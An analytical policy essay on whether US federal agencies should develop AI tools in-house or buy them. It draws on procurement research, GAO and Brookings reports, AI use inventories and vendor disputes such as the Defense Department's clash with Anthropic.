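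Full publication would at least treat large and small firms alike. In the invented example, though, the 24 small violators could then rewrite their filings too, and the tool might catch nobody. ACUS's *Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* suggests a compromise. It advises agencies that the risk of gaming can justify telling the public less about enforcement tools than about tools that decide claims, and that they might give priority to openness towards courts, Congress or their own officials. Karanicolas puts more weight on openness to the public, and argues that an agency should withhold information only if releasing it would clearly harm enforcement and the harm would outweigh the public interest. By that test, the SEC could probably publish the share of small firms among those its tool flags, and how often examiners find a violation at firms of each size. Those figures would show much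 of the unfairness Engstrom worries about without telling anyone how to reword a filing.

### Could a contract do as well?

An agency could deal with much of the leak problem by contract. It could bar a supplier from working for firms the agency regulates, limit which of the supplier's employees see the model, and end the contract if details got out. Such terms would have directly addressed the patent office's problem. But they would reduce the number of bidders and probably raise the price, especially in finance, where the companies that know most about trading data may already work for banks. They would also be hard to enforce, because advice based on inside knowledge can look like ordinary expertise, though the ethics rules for government employees have the same weakness. In-house work therefore seems to offer little extra protection against leaks unless every capable supplier has clients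 in the regulated industry.

To test whether in-house tools are harder to game, researchers would need to compare how quickly built and bought tools lose accuracy once the people being examined start adapting. They would also need random examinations to find the violators each tool misses. Engstrom and colleagues had no such comparison in 2020. In 2024, Karanicolas cited their report when discussing the risk of leaks, but used a hypothetical insider as the example rather than a documented case.

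Tools built in-house are also getting harder to distinguish from those bought from outside. The Center for Progressive Reform, a research and advocacy group, points out that SweetREX, which two federal agencies have used in writing regulations, runs mainly on Google's Gemini model. If an agency built an enforcement tool the same way, a dishonest firm could rent the same model and practise on it, even if the agency's own staff wrote every instruction and kept them all secret.

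## What is the case for buying, and can agencies still build?

An agency that builds its tool on a rented model has already bought the part that cost the most to make. Engstrom and his co-authors wrote before such models were common, but even then they conceded that companies may produce more sophisticated tools for less money. Companies can hire people agencies can't afford, which Engstrom and his co-authors attribute to tight budgets, legal caps on federal salaries, and the political awkwardness of paying a programmer very well. The government has since created a job category for data scientists, which made hiring easier but left the pay caps in place.

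They explain companies' cost advantage by citing a long academic literature on tighter management and better incentives. A company can pay bonuses and dismiss poor performers more easily than an agency can. A software company can also spread a product's cost over many customers, while an agency that writes its own tool pays for all of it.

Figures from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, strengthen this case. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) cites Stanford research showing that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60% a year earlier, and that companies invested more than $250 billion in AI that year. Congress had recently set aside about $1.7 billion for AI across the government, less than 1% of what companies invested, so no agency is going to train its own rival to Gemini.

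Software an agency buys can also be easier to drop than software it builds. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) paid for a tool that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts, then dropped it in January 2023 because it wasn't enough of an improvement to justify the extra cost. An agency can drop software it built too, but by then it may have a team whose jobs depend on the project.

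Low prices aren't guaranteed, though. The Army turned down a proposal to license AI for a new infantry vehicle at around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in total.

### Partnerships and prizes

Engstrom and colleagues describe a third route, in which an agency works with a university or professional body, or offers a prize for the best solution to a problem. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, has worked with Stanford. Federal prize money grew from $247,000 in fiscal year 2011 to more than $30 million in 2016. The route's appeal is that the agency draws on talent it could never hire and pays only for winning entries.

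But for half of the 28 competitions the team found, there was no public sign that the agency had adopted the winning technology or planned to. Some agencies may have used an entry without announcing it, and an unused prototype costs fairly little. The bigger difficulty is that the winners are outsiders who may know little about the office that will use their work. Someone at the agency still has to turn the entry into a working system, so competitions probably suit agencies that already have engineers.

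Agencies with similar tasks can also pool their efforts. The Food and Drug Administration looks for patterns in reports of drug side effects, and the road safety agency looks for them in complaints about cars. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that a central team could build shared infrastructure for such tasks.

### Better buying

The main rival to Engstrom's remedy is to reform how agencies buy, and it also relies on a central team. *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger 2019) opens with COMPAS, software that Wisconsin courts used in sentencing to estimate the risk that a defendant would reoffend. One defendant, Loomis, challenged it up to the state's supreme court, but no court could establish how the software took account of gender. Mulligan and Bamberger found no sign that the state had ever discussed how it should do so, and the state seems to have left that choice to the vendor.

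Mulligan and Bamberger blame a "procurement mindset". Government purchasing rules protect price, competition and fairness between bidders, and generally only a losing bidder can challenge the result. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat a design choice that makes policy like any other policy. The agency would have to consult experts and the public and give its reasons, and a court could strike down an arbitrary choice. They also want the software to show its built-in assumptions to the staff who use it and let them object.

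One of their examples suggests a contractor can work this way. Under contract, the United Network for Organ Sharing supplies the software that allocates donated organs to patients in the United States. Committees of specialists debate the allocation rules, and anyone can look up the factors and how much each counts. Organ allocation is unusual because people saw from the start that it was both technical and political. Still, it's a good counterexample to the idea that using outside suppliers means secrecy.

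Mulligan and Bamberger agree with Engstrom that a government shouldn't use technology to govern unless it has access to technical expertise. But they think it can get that expertise by hiring experts, borrowing them from another agency or consulting outsiders. They prefer the model of the U.S. Digital Service and 18F, a team at the General Services Administration (GSA) that helped other agencies build and buy software. An engineer on loan from 18F would have known far less about disability law than the lawyer who built Insight, but a small agency might otherwise have had no engineer.

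Cohen, Dvoskin and colleagues (2024) go further in *Provisioning Digital Tools and Systems for Government Use*, a Georgetown University concept paper that Bamberger co-signed. They ask agencies to put less weight on "make vs. buy". They object that federal law has favoured private suppliers since 1979, which settles the choice before anyone has asked what the public needs. Under their proposal, officials would plan a tool's whole life before hearing from vendors. Bidders would have to disclose how their systems work and how they trained them, and give up trade secrecy claims as far as possible.

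They call in-house development capability "essential" and want every agency to have the budget for a team, though they don't think government must build everything. They want agencies to be able to choose between building and buying, rather than having to buy because they lack staff. They also warn that an in-house team will probably still depend on one company's cloud computing service. The paper draws on workshops with academics and officials rather than a comparison of results. It also doesn't address what the proposals would cost, which is a weakness because much of the case for buying is about money.

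One of their examples also counts against a simple preference for in-house work. GSA's own developers built Login.gov, a shared sign-in service, and left out the facial comparison that a federal standard required because they doubted its accuracy and fairness. GSA's inspector general then reported that the agency had misled its customers about meeting the standard. Cohen and colleagues think the developers should have been free to depart from the standard if they documented their reasons. The developers may well have been right about the technology, but they were also deciding public policy themselves, which is the shift of power to technologists that Engstrom describes in the 2024 essay.

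### What city buyers can get from vendors

Better buying depends on vendors answering questions, and many don't. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024 and checked their accounts against the cities' policies and purchasing handbooks. Five of the cities could not develop AI themselves.

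Much of the cities' AI never went through formal bidding. Employees used free services, bought cheap subscriptions on a government purchasing card, accepted donated software or joined another government's contract. One city's pilot of generative AI, which writes text or makes images, cost $5. A rule that requires bidders to explain their training data wouldn't apply to a purchase made without bidding. When cities asked questions, vendors often refused to answer, citing intellectual property. Some vendors also wouldn't let a city switch off new AI features in software it already relied on.

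The employees who coped best had both some expertise and the authority to use it. When a vendor called basic performance figures "proprietary", one IT director was able to walk away because city policy required her approval for the purchase. Staff in another city had to invent their own measures to check whether their gunshot detection system still worked, because the vendor offered none. A privacy manager elsewhere asked vendors for accuracy statistics but had nobody who could tell whether the answers were good. Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities need to build internal capacity, more to question and test products than to write them.

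Johnson and colleagues recruited a small sample through personal contacts, and it leans towards large cities. Smaller towns are probably worse off. The researchers didn't interview vendors, who may have had better reasons for refusing than the employees knew.

### Federal buyers and their experts

Federal agencies are much bigger customers, but they report some of the same problems. For its April 2026 review, GAO studied 13 AI purchases at four agencies in depth, analysed 44 contracts and agreements, and interviewed officials at those agencies and the Department of Commerce. Officials at all five agencies said they had too little access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers. A VA team buying software to help assess benefits claims struggled to set criteria for choosing between bidders because it lacked people who understood the technology.

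The trade-offs GAO describes are all between ways of buying. An agency that writes its own requirements gets terms that suit it, but VA leaders said a contract can take two years to award. Taking what a vendor offers is faster, but the agency may have no protection if costs rise or the model becomes less reliable. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract to meet a deadline for a tool that helped communities plan for disasters, and then couldn't make the vendor test the tool after the award. FEMA has since retired it. Because GAO chose only projects that involved contracts, its review can't show whether any of these agencies would have done better by building.

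The most encouraging case is Maven, a military system that picks out potential targets in images for people to assess. The Defense Department first paid for it without clear requirements and couldn't hold the vendors to their promises. The programme later brought in computer scientists and testers, wrote firmer terms, and gave several companies small contracts so it could try their products before committing to a larger purchase. This account comes from officials describing their own programme, so it deserves some caution, but it fits the view that buyers make better purchases when they have technologists on their team.

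### Who develops federal AI now?

Agencies now publish yearly inventories of their AI, which should show whether the 2020 finding still holds. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 uses at 56 agencies in the latest inventory, up 105% from 1,757 the year before. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the Brookings Institution, a think tank, puts the growth at 69%. The two rates probably differ because they start from different 2024 totals, since PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies* gives 2,133 for that year.

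The record of who developed these tools is much poorer. Martorana (2025), then the federal chief information officer, reported in *AI in Action* that agencies had developed about half of the 2024 uses in-house, close to the 53% that Engstrom's team found. Most entries in the 2025 inventory don't include this information. Among the roughly 1,600 that do, Brookings found that contractors had worked on about 63%, alone or with agency staff, which leaves about 37% built entirely in-house.

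Despite the apparent sharp fall, these figures can't show whether agencies build more or less of their AI than they did. The two counts measure different things. Engstrom's team asked who the main developer was, so a tool that agency staff built with some outside help could count as in-house in 2020 and as contractor work in 2025. The missing entries matter even more. If contractors worked on all of them, the purely in-house share of the whole inventory would be about 16%, and if they worked on none, it would be about 72%.

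In the 2025 data, in-house work and contracting are about equally common among projects that agencies haven't yet deployed, but contractors had a part in 72% of the tools in full use. Brookings suggests that newer projects may rely more on agency staff because agencies have become more capable, or that agencies may be able to build a prototype but need a company to turn it into a working system. Which explanation is right should become clearer as agencies deploy or abandon the current prototypes.

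### Rules that need staff

White House policy now includes much of what the procurement reformers wanted. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to involve technical, legal and privacy experts in AI purchases and to write contract terms on data ownership and on avoiding dependence on one vendor. It also said that agencies should test a system before buying it and that any independent evaluation should use data the vendor can't see. Separate orders that spring directed agencies to buy commercial products wherever practicable and to route more purchasing through GSA. Buying is therefore closer to the default than it was when Engstrom and his colleagues argued against it.

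Agencies need people to carry out these instructions, and the government has been losing them. Brookings points to departures from the U.S. Digital Service and cuts to 18F, the two teams Mulligan and Bamberger had used as their model. GSA closed 18F in March 2025. Many of the AI specialists the Biden administration recruited were still on probation when the cuts began, which made them easy to dismiss. Brookings couldn't establish how many had left. From the start of 2025 until Brookings published its report in April 2026, the government advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise, compared with 318 listings mentioning AI skills in 2024 alone.

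The Trump administration has also announced the U.S. Tech Force, which brings in technologists from industry and elsewhere for two years. That's useful for a short project, but if a contract takes two years to award, as VA leaders say it can, a recruit could help write the requirements and leave before the software arrives. Tools are "high-impact" if their output is a main basis for important decisions. More than 85% of the deployed high-impact tools in the 2025 inventory lack some of the risk information that the White House requires.

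### Building on a rented model

The choice between making and buying has also become harder to state. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which people build many applications, and agencies have adopted these models quickly. In an earlier review of 11 agencies, GAO found that their use of generative AI grew ninefold between 2023 and 2024. A tool built on a foundation model has at least four layers, and an agency can make or buy each one separately.

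SweetREX, the tool for reviewing regulations, shows how the model, application, data and evaluation fit together. Most of the model layer is Google's Gemini. The application is the software around it, including the written instructions for what Gemini should look for in a rule. The data are the regulations and statutes it works on. Evaluation means checking its answers, for instance by counting the requirements it wrongly called unnecessary. If an inventory lists SweetREX as "developed" by either government or a company, the entry will be misleading.

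Engstrom's argument applies much more strongly to some of these layers than to others. He and his colleagues wanted insiders to make the legal choices, and in SweetREX many of those choices are in the instructions. An agency lawyer can write and revise the instructions without knowing how to train a model. Evaluation also needs inside knowledge, because somebody has to decide what counts as a mistake. GSA already does some evaluation for USAi, a service that gives agencies access to several companies' models. GSA staff run the models through a set of tests over time, partly to see whether a new version is worth its higher price. Agencies have the least hope of building the model itself, which can also be the hardest layer to inspect.

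AI coding tools may tip the balance further towards building in-house. Suppose a contractor could write a program for $1 million and agency staff could write it for $1.3 million, but drafting and enforcing the contract would cost another $200,000. Buying is cheaper by $100,000. Now suppose coding tools halve the cost of writing the program for both. Buying now costs $700,000, including the contract work, and building costs $650,000. Building is cheaper even though the contractor can still write the program for less, because the tools did not reduce the cost of drafting and enforcing the contract.

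This is only arithmetic, and the result would change if AI also made contracts cheaper to write and police. It also leaves out the costs that come after the program is written. Officials on an Army AI project told GAO that buyers often budget for training a model and forget the computing infrastructure they'll need for years afterwards. Someone must also review the code, secure it and fix it when the law changes. If nobody at the agency understands a program that an AI tool wrote, the agency is little better off than if a vendor had kept the code secret. Cheaper coding should help most with small tools for a single office, where the author is also a user.

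### On the supplier's terms

An agency that writes its own application still depends on the company that supplies the model, as the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic showed. The department used Anthropic's model Claude partly through a contract with Palantir. In early 2026 it wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department labelled the company a supply chain risk, a label that Anthropic challenged in court.

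People disagree about which side was right, and some will be glad that a supplier could say no to the military. Either way, an agency's tool that ran on Claude might stop working because of a dispute the agency had no part in, even if its own staff had written the whole application. The agency could protect itself by designing the application so that another model could replace Claude, and by keeping test cases to check that the replacement worked as well as Claude had.

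An open-weight model gives more protection, because an agency can download it and run it on its own computers, and the developer can't then withdraw it. A rule that GSA proposed in June 2026 could make such models harder to use. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that the rule would pass some of a contractor's duties on to whoever made the model. Nvidia objected that the publisher of an open model may have no dealings with the government and couldn't comply, and that the rule would therefore shut these models out of federal contracts. Palantir objected to being held responsible for models it doesn't control, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Both companies have a commercial interest in the outcome, but Nvidia's objection also matters to agencies. An agency with its own engineers might download an open model without a contractor,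 but an agency without them would probably need a contractor to run it, and so could lose the option.
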